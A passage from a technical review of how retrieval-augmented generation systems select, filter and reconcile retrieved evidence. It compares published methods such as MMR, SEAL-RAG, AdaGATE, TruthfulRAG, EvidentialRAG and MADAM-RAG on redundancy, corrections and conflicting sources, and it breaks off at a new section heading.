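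Greedy selection can miss the best set, because an early choice may rule out a better combination. A classic theorem limits the loss to 37% of the best possible score if adding a passage never lowers the score and never adds more to a large set than to a smaller one within it (a property called submodularity). Peng and colleagues treat their score as approximately submodular and subtract from the guarantee an amount that grows with β, the size of the set and the highest similarity between two passages.

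In the ten-passage example, a typical full set scores 3.5. If the candidates include near-copies with a similarity of 0.95, the allowance is 5.4, which is larger than the score, so the guarantee is uninformative for the redundant collections the method is meant to handle. The first condition in fact holds exactly as long as no similarity is negative. The second fails because the overlap penalty can lower the score. The theorem also applies only to the score, not to the language model's answer.

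Peng and colleagues tested AdaGReS on Natural Questions and a collection of drug documents, against a baseline that selected the same number of passages by relevance alone. They measured intersection over union, the number of passages in both the selected set and the reference set divided by the number in either. AdaGReS scored higher on both collections, by as much as 8 to 15 points on some of the hardest Natural Questions. The gain on the drug documents was limited, and the researchers suggest this is because a general embedding model has trouble telling repetition from complementary statements about the same drug.

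These results show only that AdaGReS selects better evidence than a baseline with no overlap penalty. The study doesn't compare AdaGReS with MMR, and it shows generated answers for only one question, about an engine's airflow sensor. The answer based on AdaGReS's selection was longer, but its extra details, such as the effects of altitude and of a faulty sensor, don't appear in any of the three quoted passages and may have come from the model's training data.

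### When a penalty helps

LangChain and LlamaIndex, two popular toolkits for building RAG systems, both offer MMR as an option. Brouillette, Kagabo and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Balance*, tested when developers should use it. The main test used HotpotQA, whose questions each need facts from two Wikipedia articles. Each method chose five passages from the same pool of about 100, and Qwen3.8-27B answered the questions using those five.

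| Selection | Needed articles found | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance alone | 78.7% | 50.8% |
| MMR, λ = 0.9 | 78.0% | 50.3% |
| MMR, λ = 0.7 | 72.8% | 47.6% |
| MMR, λ = 0.5 | 58.6% | 41.6% |

As the redundancy penalty increased, more of the needed evidence was lost and fewer answers were correct. One question needed the articles "1925 Birthday Honours" and "George V". Ranking by relevance alone returned five honours lists from different years. MMR with λ = 0.5 dropped the other lists but replaced them with articles on subjects such as Edward VII and a Marquess of Bath, and still missed "George V".

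The team then added copies with their sentences reordered, keeping the number of candidates fixed. MMR, with λ tuned on separate questions, overtook relevance alone when between 0.12% and 0.30% of the candidate pairs were near-duplicates (similarity above 0.95), or roughly 6 to 15 of the 4,950 pairs in a pool of 100 passages. At the highest level of duplication, relevance alone found 52.7% of the needed articles and MMR found 74.9%.

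That test was deliberately harsh, because half the copies came from the needed articles. Overlapping chunks are a more natural source of repetition. When neighbouring chunks shared 75% of their text, MMR found 76.6% of the needed articles on HotpotQA, compared with 75.0% for relevance alone. On MuSiQue the difference was larger, 85.0% against 73.2%. On SciFact, where most claims have a single relevant document, tuned MMR made no significant difference at any level of added copying. This fits Ross and colleagues' finding that extra copies do little harm when one document is enough.

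Brouillette and colleagues turn this into a rule. The system first takes the most relevant passages and calculates how many distinct passages they are equivalent to, which is 1 for five copies and 5 for five unrelated texts. It applies the overlap penalty only if the result is smaller than the number of pieces of evidence the question needs. When the team fitted the threshold to HotpotQA data, the best value was 1.83, close to the two articles each question requires. The experiments took the number of pieces needed from the datasets' annotations, but a working system would have to estimate it.

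### Corrections look like duplicates

The passages added in those tests were all true repeats, but a correction can look just like a repeat. Suppose the system has already chosen the Hartwell library's old page, which gives a closing time of 6 p.m., and a new notice copies that page but changes the time to 5 p.m. The notice might have the same scores as the newspaper copy, with a relevance of 0.88 and a similarity to the old page of 0.95, so its gain is also 0.405. A page about the swimming pool next door, with a relevance of 0.70 and a similarity of 0.30, has a gain of 0.55. If only one more passage fits, the system adds the pool page, and the generator receives the old closing time and the pool's hours but not the correction.

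Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, explains why this happens. Reversing an instruction usually means changing only a word or two, while restating it faithfully can replace nearly every word. In the test texts, a typical reversal shared about 72% of its vocabulary with the original, while a full rewording shared about 6%. There was a similarity of 0.96 between "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" and the same sentence beginning with "Administer".

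LangChain includes a redundancy filter that drops a document when its similarity to another exceeds 0.95. In Frias's tests, it dropped the document that disagreed 20% to 90% of the time, depending on the embedding model. Changed quantities were especially hard to detect. With one production system's embedding model, texts with a changed quantity usually scored closer to the original than faithful rewordings did. The AUROC for telling the two apart was 0.16 on one set of texts and 0.07 on another, where 0.5 is chance. Corrections to closing times, prices and dates are changes of this kind.

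The samples were small, with ten pairs for each combination of wording and meaning, and one language model generated all the texts in a single style. But other work is consistent with these findings. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example of a sentence with a similarity of 0.96 to a version that agrees with it and 0.98 to one that negates it. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) notes that the usual definition of similarity in this field depends mainly on topic and leaves out negation.

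Better embedding models help to some extent. The best two that Frias tested separated reversals from paraphrases with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90 when both shared the same amount of wording with the original. But no single threshold worked well, because the best threshold shifted by a median of 0.26 depending on the amount of shared wording. A model trained to judge whether one text entails another scored 0.83 on the development texts but only 0.53 on new ones.

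*Cross-Attention Calibrated Deduplication for Retrieval-Augmented Generation System* (2026) describes a filter in which a model reads a new chunk together with each of its closest matches, then estimates the probability that the chunk is a duplicate and how much new information it contains. This could keep a correction if one changed figure in a familiar text counts as enough new information. A filter that shows one report per copy chain carries a similar risk, because it keeps the earliest report and would discard a corrected reprint.

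### Replacing passages to fill a gap

Other methods try to identify what the answer needs before discarding anything. The tests of the four methods below did not pair outdated passages with their corrections, so they measure whether a filter keeps relevant evidence but not whether it keeps the corrected version.

Lahmy and Yozevitch (2025), in *Replace, Don't Expand*, designed SEAL-RAG for questions that combine facts from several documents. It holds the number of passages at k and replaces weak ones:

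1. An ordinary search returns k passages.
2. A language model lists the entities, relations and dates in them, and compares the list with what the question requires.
3. For each gap, such as a missing founding date, it writes a short new search query.
4. Each new passage scores points for filling a gap, supporting an uncertain fact or adding a new one, and loses points for overlap. The best new passage replaces the worst old one if its score is clearly higher.
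5. The cycle repeats until the evidence seems sufficient or the system reaches a limit.

SEAL-RAG can still include a passage that resembles another if it adds missing evidence, because overlap is only one part of the score. The table compares SEAL-RAG with ordinary RAG on 1,000 questions from HotpotQA and 200 from 2WikiMultiHopQA, a similar dataset. Precision is the share of supplied passages that come from the needed articles, and recall is the share of needed articles that the system supplied.

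| Test and generator | Method | Correct answers | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, k = 3, gpt-4o-mini | Ordinary RAG | 63% | 49% | 72% |
| | SEAL-RAG | 69% | 84% | 44% |
| HotpotQA, k = 3, gpt-4.1 | Ordinary RAG | 68% | 49% | 72% |
| | SEAL-RAG | 76% | 91% | 73% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, k = 5, gpt-4o | Ordinary RAG | 62% | 34% | 75% |
| | SEAL-RAG | 74% | 96% | 77% |

Answers improved in all three tests. In the second and third, SEAL-RAG had a smaller lead over the best of the other adaptive retrieval methods. With gpt-4.1, for instance, the best of these answered 73% of the HotpotQA questions correctly.

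With gpt-4o-mini, however, SEAL-RAG supplied far less of the needed evidence than ordinary RAG. HotpotQA questions need two articles, so a recall of 44% means SEAL-RAG supplied an average of 0.88 needed articles per question. With a precision of 84%, the generator must have received about one passage per question, although k was 3.

In *AdaGATE*, Guo, Wang and Wang (2026) found the reason in SEAL-RAG's code, which doesn't use the scoring formula in step 4. Instead, it prompts a language model to choose the fewest entities needed to answer, and the model usually picks one. When asked whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, the system discarded the page on Wood and still answered correctly, perhaps from memory. The model could not answer from memory if the fact were newer than its training data.

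The published results therefore provide little evidence about replacing passages while keeping their number fixed, or about the overlap penalty. They provide better evidence for searching again for specific missing information. When the prompt held a single passage, the first round of new searches raised accuracy on HotpotQA from 29% to 64%, averaged over four models, and four more rounds raised it only to 70%.

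### Better evidence without better answers

AdaGATE, which Guo and colleagues developed from SEAL-RAG, scores passages with a formula that adds points for direct relevance to the question. The number of passages it selects can vary. It finds the largest drop in the ranked scores, takes the passages above the drop and two more as candidates, and adds the best of them within a budget of 3,000 tokens.

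The team tested it on 200 HotpotQA questions with gpt-4o-mini. One version nearly doubled the collection by adding paraphrases and partial copies of the needed passages. Another added scrambled passages and passages from other questions. Adaptive-k, one of the baselines, cuts off the results at the largest drop in similarity and does not penalize overlap. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers, followed by the evidence F1, which combines precision and recall.

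| Method | Original collection | Added redundancy | Added noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 58.5 / 0.601 | 47.5 / 0.615 | 59.5 / 0.605 |
| Adaptive-k | 69.0 / 0.408 | 72.5 / 0.187 | 64.5 / 0.414 |
| SEAL-RAG, up to 3 rounds | 68.5 / 0.549 | 65.0 / 0.595 | 61.5 / 0.540 |
| AdaGATE, up to 3 rounds | 64.5 / 0.620 | 59.5 / 0.712 | 57.5 / 0.627 |

AdaGATE had the best evidence score of these methods in all three conditions, but Adaptive-k and SEAL-RAG gave more correct answers in each. Under redundancy, Adaptive-k beat AdaGATE by 13 points on correct answers, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance even with 200 questions. Adaptive-k gave the model 14 documents and about 1,600 tokens per question, compared with 2 documents and 232 tokens for AdaGATE. At these lengths, including many repetitive passages did less harm than leaving out a needed one.

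Guo and colleagues credit the overlap penalty for AdaGATE's higher evidence score under redundancy. But ordinary RAG has no such penalty, and its precision also rose, from 0.559 to 0.862. This is probably because copies of the needed articles filled the results and the scoring counts each title once. AdaGATE's recall fell from 0.745 to 0.685, so it also lost some needed evidence when copies were present.

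When the retrieved evidence was redundant, AdaGATE's accuracy was 12 percentage points higher than ordinary RAG's, and it used fewer tokens. But it sometimes refused to answer when indirect evidence would have been enough. Since it never used more than a fraction of its 3,000-token budget, the experiment doesn't show how it would choose evidence under a tight budget.

### Selecting sentences and table cells

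A system can also save tokens by keeping only the useful parts of each passage. *CURATOR* (Dasgupta, Parikh and Gangadharaiah, 2026) divides the retrieved passages into pieces, which are sentences and table cells. A model with about 4.5 billion parameters reads the question and the pieces together and scores each piece. The system then adds the highest-scoring pieces until the budget is full.

The pieces need to be read together because some are useful only in combination, as in the question about the 1904 Olympics. The original model got worse at picking out useful pieces as the set grew, so the team trained it on sets of 8 to 128 pieces with different proportions of useful ones.

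The researchers compared a 120-billion-parameter model's answers on MuSiQue and on MultiHiertt, a set of questions about financial reports. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The baseline at each budget is the best of three other selection methods.

| Token budget | MuSiQue, best baseline | MuSiQue, CURATOR | MultiHiertt, best baseline | MultiHiertt, CURATOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
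| 128 | 40.3 | 48.7 | 42.4 | 48.4 |
| 512 | 52.4 | 55.7 | 53.2 | 55.5 |
| 1,024 | 53.7 | 55.0 | 54.7 | 55.8 |
| 2,048 | 56.6 | 56.8 | 55.2 | 55.1 |

Both evidence selection and answers improved, but the advantage in answers disappeared at 2,048 tokens, well below the 16,000-token default of OpenAI's file search. At 128 tokens, much of the benefit came from selecting smaller pieces of text. A standard reranker scored 19.3% on MuSiQue when it selected larger chunks and 39.7% when it selected sentences.

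Selection still loses evidence when the token budget is tight. On FEVEROUS, a fact-checking dataset, CURATOR kept every annotated piece of evidence for 26.8% of claims at 128 tokens and for 90.4% at 2,048. The best baseline did so for 18.3% and 79.9%. The reduction in tokens applies only to the final prompt, because the selector processed about 11,400 tokens per question in one test.

CURATOR does not penalize overlap, so two sentences that state the same fact can both score highly and use up the budget. But it also doesn't lower a correction's score for resembling the text it corrects.

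### A guarantee on the evidence kept

None of these methods lets a developer decide in advance how much relevant evidence the filter may lose. *Principled Context Engineering for RAG* (Chakraborty, Yang and colleagues, 2025) makes this possible with conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a threshold from labelled examples.

One filtering method splits documents into snippets of about 500 characters and scores each one against the question, using either embedding similarity or a rating from GPT-4o. To set a threshold that keeps 90% of the relevant snippets, it takes the relevant snippets for a separate set of questions and ranks them from best score to worst. With 99 such snippets, the threshold is the score of the 90th. If new questions resemble the earlier ones, a relevant snippet has at least a 90% chance of passing.

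The guarantee applies to each snippet, not to each question. If an answer needs three snippets and each passes independently with probability 0.9, all three pass only 73% of the time.

The filter met its targets on two collections of news documents. For one of them, NeuCLIR, the team also scored the generated answers against facts that human assessors had listed. Answers generated without a filter scored 0.69.

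| Target share of relevant snippets kept | Embedding filter: answer score | Embedding filter: text removed | GPT-4o filter: answer score | GPT-4o filter: text removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.72 | 22.2% | 0.71 | 46.5% |
| 90% | 0.70 | 35.0% | 0.70 | 58.0% |
| 80% | 0.68 | 52.8% | 0.68 | 57.8% |

The gains at the 95% and 90% targets are small but statistically significant, and the scores at 80% don't differ significantly from the unfiltered score. Chakraborty and colleagues report that filtering shrinks the context by a factor of two to three, but the best answers came when it cut the context by only 22%, a factor of 1.3.

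The team also compared the method with a hand-picked similarity threshold of 0.50, which removed 35% of the text but kept only 76% of the relevant snippets on average. The embedding filter removed the same 35% at its 90% target. That filter also applies a single similarity threshold to all questions, so two thresholds that remove the same amount of text should keep about the same snippets. Some of the reported advantage may therefore come from differences in how the team averaged the results. Calibration mainly helps developers by letting them choose the threshold for a stated target instead of guessing.

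Chakraborty and colleagues suggest that most of the discarded text was redundant or irrelevant, but the filter never compares snippets with each other. Two exact copies get the same embedding score, so the filter keeps both or drops both. The guarantee also depends on relevance labels, which a language model assigned based on whether each snippet supports an answer to the question. The Hartwell library's outdated page would probably count as relevant, so the filter would be as likely to keep it as the notice that corrects it.

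## Should contradictions be resolved before the model sees them?

Filters that score relevance and overlap don't determine which of two conflicting passages is right. A system could add a step that does, and remove the passage judged wrong before generation. Or it could include both passages in the prompt and have the model report the disagreement.

Generators often choose badly between contradictory statements, which is a reason to remove one beforehand. In the test by Poikarayil and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B chose a correction over the outdated statement less than half the time, so removing one of the two at random might have worked about as well. But a filter can also remove the wrong statement, and the argument for keeping both is that the prompt would then contain no sign of the mistake.

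Whether to resolve a contradiction before the model sees it depends on the kind of conflict and on what the question asks. If a museum's old page gives the ticket price as £8 and its current page gives £10, a visitor who asks what a ticket costs needs only the current price, so the old page can be removed. A visitor who asks how much the price has risen needs both pages. If someone asks whether paracetamol works better than a placebo and the retrieved studies disagree, removing one side would make an open question look settled.

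### Telling the model what kind of conflict it faces

Cattan and colleagues also used their labelled queries to test whether identifying the type of conflict improves a model's responses. The plain prompt contained only the question and the search results. In a two-step version, the model predicted the type and then used that prediction when answering. In a third version, the researchers supplied the correct label.

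Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether each response suited the type of conflict, and its judgements matched human ones for 89 of 100 sampled responses. The table shows the percentage of suitable responses from the same model with reasoning turned on.

| Type of conflict | Plain prompt | Model predicts the type first | Correct type supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4 | 74.7 | 90.1 |
| Compatible answers | 83.3 | 83.3 | 94.7 |
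| Outdated or mistaken source | 74.2 | 75.8 | 80.3 |
| Open dispute | 36.2 | 73.3 | 87.9 |

Predicting the type of conflict raised the overall score from 68.3% to 76.6%, and nearly all of the gain came from open disputes. In a sample of 40 failures, responses to disputes gave only one view or leaned strongly towards one. When there was no conflict or the only problem was an outdated source, the model often hedged needlessly.

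The label had little effect on whether the model found the right fact. For questions with a single correct answer, 90.8% of responses contained that answer with the plain prompt and 89.9% with the correct label. Labelling helps a model report a dispute, but picking the current price still requires a separate method.

### The newest-fact rule

Outdated facts are the easiest conflicts to settle in advance if they carry dates or version numbers. Reddy and Challaram (2026), in *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory*, tested a simple rule on numbered statements, where a higher number means a newer fact:

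1. A keyword search returns ten statements.
2. A language model lists every statement that matches the question, with its number and the answer it gives, but does not choose between them.
3. A line of code returns the answer with the highest number.

The table shows the percentage of questions that gpt-4o-mini answered correctly, with 100 questions for each length of stored history.

| Method | 6,000 tokens | 32,000 | 64,000 | 262,000 | Average |
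|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers directly from the ten statements | 63 | 70 | 75 | 61 | 67.2 |
| Model lists the candidates, then a model picks the newest | 70 | 75 | 77 | 82 | 76.0 |
| Model lists the candidates, then code picks the newest | 71 | 78 | 81 | 82 | 78.0 |

The paper was first titled *Don't Ask the LLM to Track Freshness*, but the revised version added the comparison in the middle row, which weakens that advice. Using code instead of a model for the last step gained only 2 points on average. Most of the improvement came from having the model list the candidates before code or the model chose one, although part of it may come from a lower sampling temperature (less randomness in the output). Code had a larger advantage when the list contained at least two candidates, choosing correctly 95.6% of the time compared with 89.8% for the model.

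For questions that need several facts, the system applies the rule to each fact before looking up the next. At 262,000 tokens, it answered 27% of these questions correctly with gpt-4o-mini and 41% with gpt-4o, while no previously published system had scored above 7%.

The gain did not carry over to LongMemEval, a test based on long chat histories. Reddy and Challaram used the time of each chat session in place of the version number. The newest-fact method answered 26 of 45 questions correctly and direct answering answered 29, a difference that could be due to chance.

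The rule also works only if the newest statement describes the most recent situation. *TEM* (2026), which presents a memory system for AI agents, points out that the time when information entered the memory doesn't establish when the event took effect. On the web, an article published today may quote last year's ticket price, and a rule based on publication dates would select it over the museum's own page.

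A system can mark an old fact instead of deleting it. TEM keeps every version and labels the older ones "historical". It does this before selecting evidence for the prompt, so an old price is still labeled historical even when the search misses the new one. If two values come from the same session, TEM treats both as current and leaves the conflict unresolved. The system in *Less Context, More Accuracy* (2026) records when each fact stopped being valid, so it can answer questions about the past. It calls a language model only for ambiguous cases.

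### Keeping the evidence that unsettles the model

Many passages have no reliable date. Liu, Shang and Zhang, in *TruthfulRAG*, use the generator's entropy to find conflicts between retrieved text and the model's memory:

1. The generator extracts facts as triples, such as (Hartwell library, Saturday closing time, 5 p.m.), and the system links triples that share an entity into a graph.
2. The system finds the entities and relations in the graph that best match the question, follows links up to two steps from each entity, and keeps the ten best-matching paths.
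3. The generator answers once without evidence and once with each path. The change in entropy is ΔH = H(with the path) − H(without it).
4. The final prompt contains only the paths for which ΔH exceeds a threshold.

If a notice from this spring makes the model doubt the library's old closing time, TruthfulRAG keeps the notice, provided entropy rises enough. Information Gain Pruning instead discards evidence that makes the model less certain, so it tends to remove corrections to a confident mistake.

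This method works only if the retrieved text is more reliable than the model's memory. When the memory is right, a false page can raise entropy in the same way and pass the filter. The method also compares each path only with the memory, so two pages that contradict each other can both pass.

On four question sets, TruthfulRAG averaged 78.3% to 81.3% correct, depending on the model, compared with 62.2% to 68.8% for ordinary RAG. Its lead over the best rival method was only 0.2 to 2.3 points. With GPT-4o-mini, ordinary RAG averaged 68.6%, the entropy filter alone 76.4%, the graph alone 77.4%, and both together 78.8%. Using the entropy filter to locate conflicts therefore added only about 1.4 points once the text had been converted to a graph of triples.

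The tests also favour methods that follow the retrieved text. Without retrieval, GPT-4o-mini scored 68.7% on a version of SQuAD without conflicts but 11.2% on the version with them. The conflicting version must either count altered facts as correct or consist mostly of questions the model gets wrong, and a method that follows the text does well in both cases. RealtimeQA has the most realistic conflicts, in which news has made the model's knowledge outdated. The full method scored 85.0% on RealtimeQA with GPT-4o-mini, compared with 67.3% for ordinary RAG.

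One published setting cannot be right as described. The threshold for Qwen2.5-7B is an entropy rise of 3 bits, but the entropy of ten candidate tokens can't exceed log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. Almost no path would meet that threshold, so the model would have to answer from memory. It scored 18.9% that way, compared with the reported 78.3%. The code probably calculates entropy differently from the formula.

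### Choosing evidence that separates rival answers

*Entropic Claim Resolution* begins with a set of possible answers and gives each the same probability. The system then checks claims from the retrieved text one at a time and updates the probabilities after each check. In principle, the next claim c should be the one expected to reduce the entropy of the answers A the most:

gain(c) = H(A) − E[H(A | c)]

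Suppose the library is equally likely to close at 5 p.m. or 6 p.m. Checking the claim that it now closes at 5 p.m. could settle the question and gain 1 bit of information. Checking the claim that it opens on Saturdays gains nothing, because that is true under both answers.

To save computation, the system replaces this formula with a shortcut. It takes the difference between the total probability of the answers that cite a claim and the total probability of those that don't, then multiplies it by the current entropy and by the confidence in the claim. In the library example, the claim about closing at 5 p.m. scores zero because the two probabilities are equal. If both answers cite the Saturday opening, that claim gets the highest possible score for its level of confidence. The paper defends favoring claims with a large difference as a way to reach an answer faster, but a claim that every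 answer cites can't help the system choose between them.

On 300 HotpotQA-style questions, the method matched the reference answer 29.7% of the time, compared with 31.3% for selection by relevance and 20.7% for random selection. It used almost as many claims as the relevance method (an average of 19.7 versus 19.9).

If two checked claims contradict each other, the system returns the competing answers with their probabilities instead of picking one. The researcher tested this by inserting explicit negations of retrieved claims, which are much easier to recognise than, for example, two pages that list different closing times. The method also can't recover the correct answer if it is missing from the initial set.

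### Turning disagreement into uncertainty

Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha (2026), in *EVIDENTIALRAG*, measure the conflict between passages and use it to decide how to answer. A small language model extracts the answer each passage supports and scores the strength of the evidence. If there are M candidate answers and a passage provides evidence e_j for answer j, then

belief in answer j = e_j / S, uncertainty = M / S, where S = M + Σ e_j

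The system combines the passages one at a time. At each step it calculates the conflict K by summing the products of beliefs in different answers. It moves 60% of K into the uncertainty and divides the remaining belief among the answers in proportion to their undisputed support. If the final uncertainty is below 0.35, the model answers directly. Between 0.35 and 0.65 it reports the disagreement, and at 0.65 or above it abstains.

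In the library example, suppose the old page C and the new notice D each provide 8 units of evidence for the closing time they state. With two candidate answers, S is 10, so each passage has a belief of 0.8 and an uncertainty of 0.2. The conflict is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The table applies the published formulas to this invented case.

| Passages, in the order combined | Belief in 5 p.m. | Belief in 6 p.m. | Uncertainty | Action |
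|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, D | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.42 | Report both times |
| C, D, copy of C | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.22 | Answer "6 p.m." |
| C, copy of C, D | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.47 | Report both times |

A single copy of the outdated page can thus make the system give the wrong time without mentioning the conflict, depending on the order of the passages. The method treats every passage as equally reliable and independent, and ignores dates. Removing duplicates first would prevent this error but wouldn't identify the current closing time.

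The main test used questions from CRAG, a RAG benchmark, with deliberately unreliable or contradictory evidence. The "conflict resolution" score is the share of conflicting cases in which the response acknowledges the disagreement, summarises the competing claims and avoids a firm conclusion. It does not measure how often the system finds the right answer.

| Method | Hallucination | Conflict "resolution" | Abstention |
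|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 68.4% | 12.1% | 5.2% |
| Corrective RAG, which checks retrieval quality | 45.3% | 35.2% | 25.1% |
| EvidentialRAG | 34.8% | 51.2% | 39.2% |

A response counts as a hallucination here if it makes at least one assertion that the passages or the reference answer don't support. Some of EvidentialRAG's improvement comes from answering less often. If abstentions contain no hallucinations, the rate among the remaining responses is 60% for Corrective RAG and 57% for EvidentialRAG. But abstention can't explain all of the improvement, because with higher thresholds EvidentialRAG abstained only 28.4% of the time and had a hallucination rate of 32.1%.

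EvidentialRAG's extra caution did not noticeably reduce its accuracy on ordinary questions. On MuSiQue, where the evidence doesn't conflict, it matched the reference answer 53.8% of the time, compared with 54.5% for Corrective RAG.

### What the methods need, and what they were tested on

| Method | What it needs or assumes | Conflicts in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Newest-fact rule | Version numbers or dates, and correct matching of statements about the same fact | Rewritten facts, plus 45 questions on chat histories |
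| TruthfulRAG | Accurate triples, and retrieved text more reliable than the model's memory | Constructed conflicts, plus questions on changing news |
| Entropic Claim Resolution | The right answer among the initial options, and contradictions that the system can recognise | Inserted negations |
| EvidentialRAG | Accurate extraction of claims, and equally reliable passages | Deliberately unreliable or contradictory evidence |

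None of these evaluations focuses on contradictions between pages that an ordinary search returned. Cattan and colleagues use real search results, but very few of their queries involve misinformation, so they are a weak test of how well a system rejects false pages.

*Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tests a program that resolves conflicts without a language model and can leave a conflict unresolved. One of the test datasets is QACC, a set of questions whose search results give different answers. Compared with always accepting the latest entry, the program cut the rate of wrong overwrites by 67.8%. It also decided fewer cases, and accuracy on the cases it decided improved significantly only on a synthetic dataset.

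### One reader for each document

In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025) wanted a system to preserve valid disagreement and reject false claims in the same answer. Their RAMDocs dataset has 500 ambiguous questions, with an average of 2.2 valid answers and 5.5 documents each. For example, if the question is what year Michael Jordan was born, 1963 is right for the basketball player and 1956 for the professor. The team created misinformation by replacing the correct answer in a document with a plausible wrong one, such as 1998. A response counts as correct only if it includes every valid answer and no false one.

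Their method, MADAM-RAG, has a separate agent read each document:

1. Each agent answers the question from its own document.
2. Another call to the model, the aggregator, compares the answers and writes a joint answer with an explanation.
3. Each agent reads this summary and keeps or revises its answer.
4. The process ends when no agent changes its answer, or after three rounds.

An answer that only one document supports therefore has an agent to propose it, even if several other documents agree on a different answer. The table compares MADAM-RAG with putting all the documents in one prompt. AmbigDocs tests ambiguity alone, and the part of FaithEval used here tests inconsistent evidence with one correct answer.

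| Model | AmbigDocs, one prompt | AmbigDocs, MADAM-RAG | FaithEval, one prompt | FaithEval, MADAM-RAG | RAMDocs, one prompt | RAMDocs, MADAM-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 54.2 | 58.2 | 27.3 | 43.1 | 32.6 | 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 41.2 | 52.7 | 38.5 | 57.7 | 20.6 | 26.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.5 | 63.0 | 21.0 | 38.5 | 25.0 | 28.0 |

MADAM-RAG helped in every comparison, but its gains were smallest on RAMDocs, the only dataset that combines ambiguity, misinformation and irrelevant text. Llama's gain there was 1.8 points, which could be due to chance.

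For Llama on FaithEval, the two extra rounds of debate added 5.3 points of the 15.8-point improvement. The rest came from reading the documents separately and combining the answers.

In another test with two valid answers, the team kept one document supporting the first answer and increased the number supporting the second from one to three. Accuracy with a single prompt fell by up to 8%, while MADAM-RAG's stayed roughly level. This suggests that reading documents separately helps preserve an answer that fewer documents support. It was less effective against repeated false answers. Accuracy fell for all methods as the team added up to three documents with the same false answer, although MADAM-RAG remained the most accurate.

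An agent may also reject a false claim because its model learned the correct fact in training. Li, Khondaker and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, raise this objection to benchmarks that alter public facts. Their own test uses invented company facts, so the model can't settle the conflict from memory. Decoding-time methods such as theirs act after the passages are in the prompt. As the model writes, they compare the next-token predictions that different documents produce.

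*EG-RAG* (Hong, Moon and colleagues, 2026) keeps contradictions visible without a debate. Its system selects a few relevant sentences, including at least one from each document. A classifier labels each pair as supporting, contradicting or neutral, and the system adds the resulting groups to the prompt.

With Claude Sonnet 4, EG-RAG scored 67.2% on FaithEval, compared with 48.5% for MADAM-RAG and 31.9% for ordinary RAG. On RAMDocs, MADAM-RAG led with 32.6%, ahead of EG-RAG with 31.1% and ordinary RAG with 12.0%. With either method, about two-thirds of the RAMDocs answers were still incomplete or included something false.

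Copied reports can also make one side look much stronger in EG-RAG, because it measures a group's strength by adding up the links between its sentences. Two agreeing sentences have one link, while five have ten.

### Does filtering create false certainty?

A filter that hides conflicting evidence can make the generator certain for the wrong reason, as *Entropic Claim Resolution* demonstrates. With the rule for contradictions switched off, the system selected evidence only to reduce uncertainty, which concealed conflicts between claims. It reached an entropy of 0.23 bits after about five claims, whether or not contradictions had been inserted among the candidates. With the rule on and contradictions at their highest rate, entropy was still 1.46 bits after about 30 claims.

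EvidentialRAG provides similar evidence. An older formula for combining evidence discards the conflict and rescales the remaining beliefs. For passages C and D, it would give an uncertainty of only 0.11, low enough for the system to answer directly even though the two times have equal support. In the CRAG test, 45.6% of responses contained hallucinations with this formula, compared with 34.8% when the system counted most of the conflict as uncertainty.

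Choosing too early can also make a later correction harder to use. *MoM* (2026) tested 140 cases in which two reports gave different locations for an object, and nothing indicated which was right until a later check resolved the conflict.

| How the memory handled the conflict | Correct after the later check |
|---|---|
| Recorded both reports as contested, then recorded the resolution | 97.9% |
| Stored the raw reports for the model to interpret | 57.1% |
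| Graphiti, which usually invalidated one report on arrival | 39.3% |

Before the check, the model flagged the conflict every time when given the contested record and 96.4% of the time when given the raw reports. Keeping both reports was therefore enough for the model to flag the conflict, but not to use the resolution reliably. The best method preserved the disagreement until there was evidence to resolve it, then recorded the outcome.

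These results support the objection for conflicts that are still unsettled, but they don't show that a system should keep every old price. A model that presents an outdated page as a competing view creates false doubt, and Cattan and colleagues found this kind of hedging among the failures.

Keeping both sides of a contradiction doesn't guarantee a careful decision either, since Yu and colleagues found no sign that acknowledging the contradiction made a model's later advice safer. Some conflicts also go unnoticed. In *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026), a detector that looked for opposing words identified only 18% of the memory sets that contained a conflict.

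### Does a limited budget force a choice anyway?

The practical reply to the objection is that a prompt can't hold everything. If the budget allows three passages and the answer requires two facts, each with two conflicting sources, at least one of the four passages has to be left out. Since any ranking will leave out some evidence, it is better to choose deliberately what to omit.

But a system can mention a disagreement within the budget without including both passages in full. A note such as "An older page gives 6 p.m." takes about ten tokens, compared with 200 for the whole passage. To write the note, the system must detect the conflict before truncation removes one of the pages.

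EG-RAG offers some evidence that short extracts can work. With GPT-4o-mini on FaithEval, it scored 53.9% when it selected the most relevant sentence overall plus one from each document, and 55.5% when it selected the top three. However, the published prompt formula also includes the documents, so the result doesn't show that the extracts are enough on their own.

MADAM-RAG avoids the limit on a single prompt by giving each agent one document, but this requires more computation. With 5.5 documents and three full rounds, it needs about 17 calls for the agents and three for the aggregator. EvidentialRAG took 2.1 seconds per question, compared with 1.2 for ordinary RAG.

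None of these experiments compares three options at the same token budget: full passages from both sides, one passage with a short note about the other, and one passage alone. Until one does, the safest way to save tokens is to remove repetition within each side before removing a side. If four of five passages restate one study that favours a treatment and the fifth reports a study against it, the system can keep one passage for each study, plus any details that appear only in the other three.

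## Do stronger models or larger budgets remove the problem?

Retrieving more passages often changes little and sometimes does considerable harm, even though a larger token budget could let a system keep both sides of a dispute. Recent models read long prompts better than older ones, but a single false document can still mislead them, especially when they have to search for the evidence themselves.

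### Retrieving up to 500 passages

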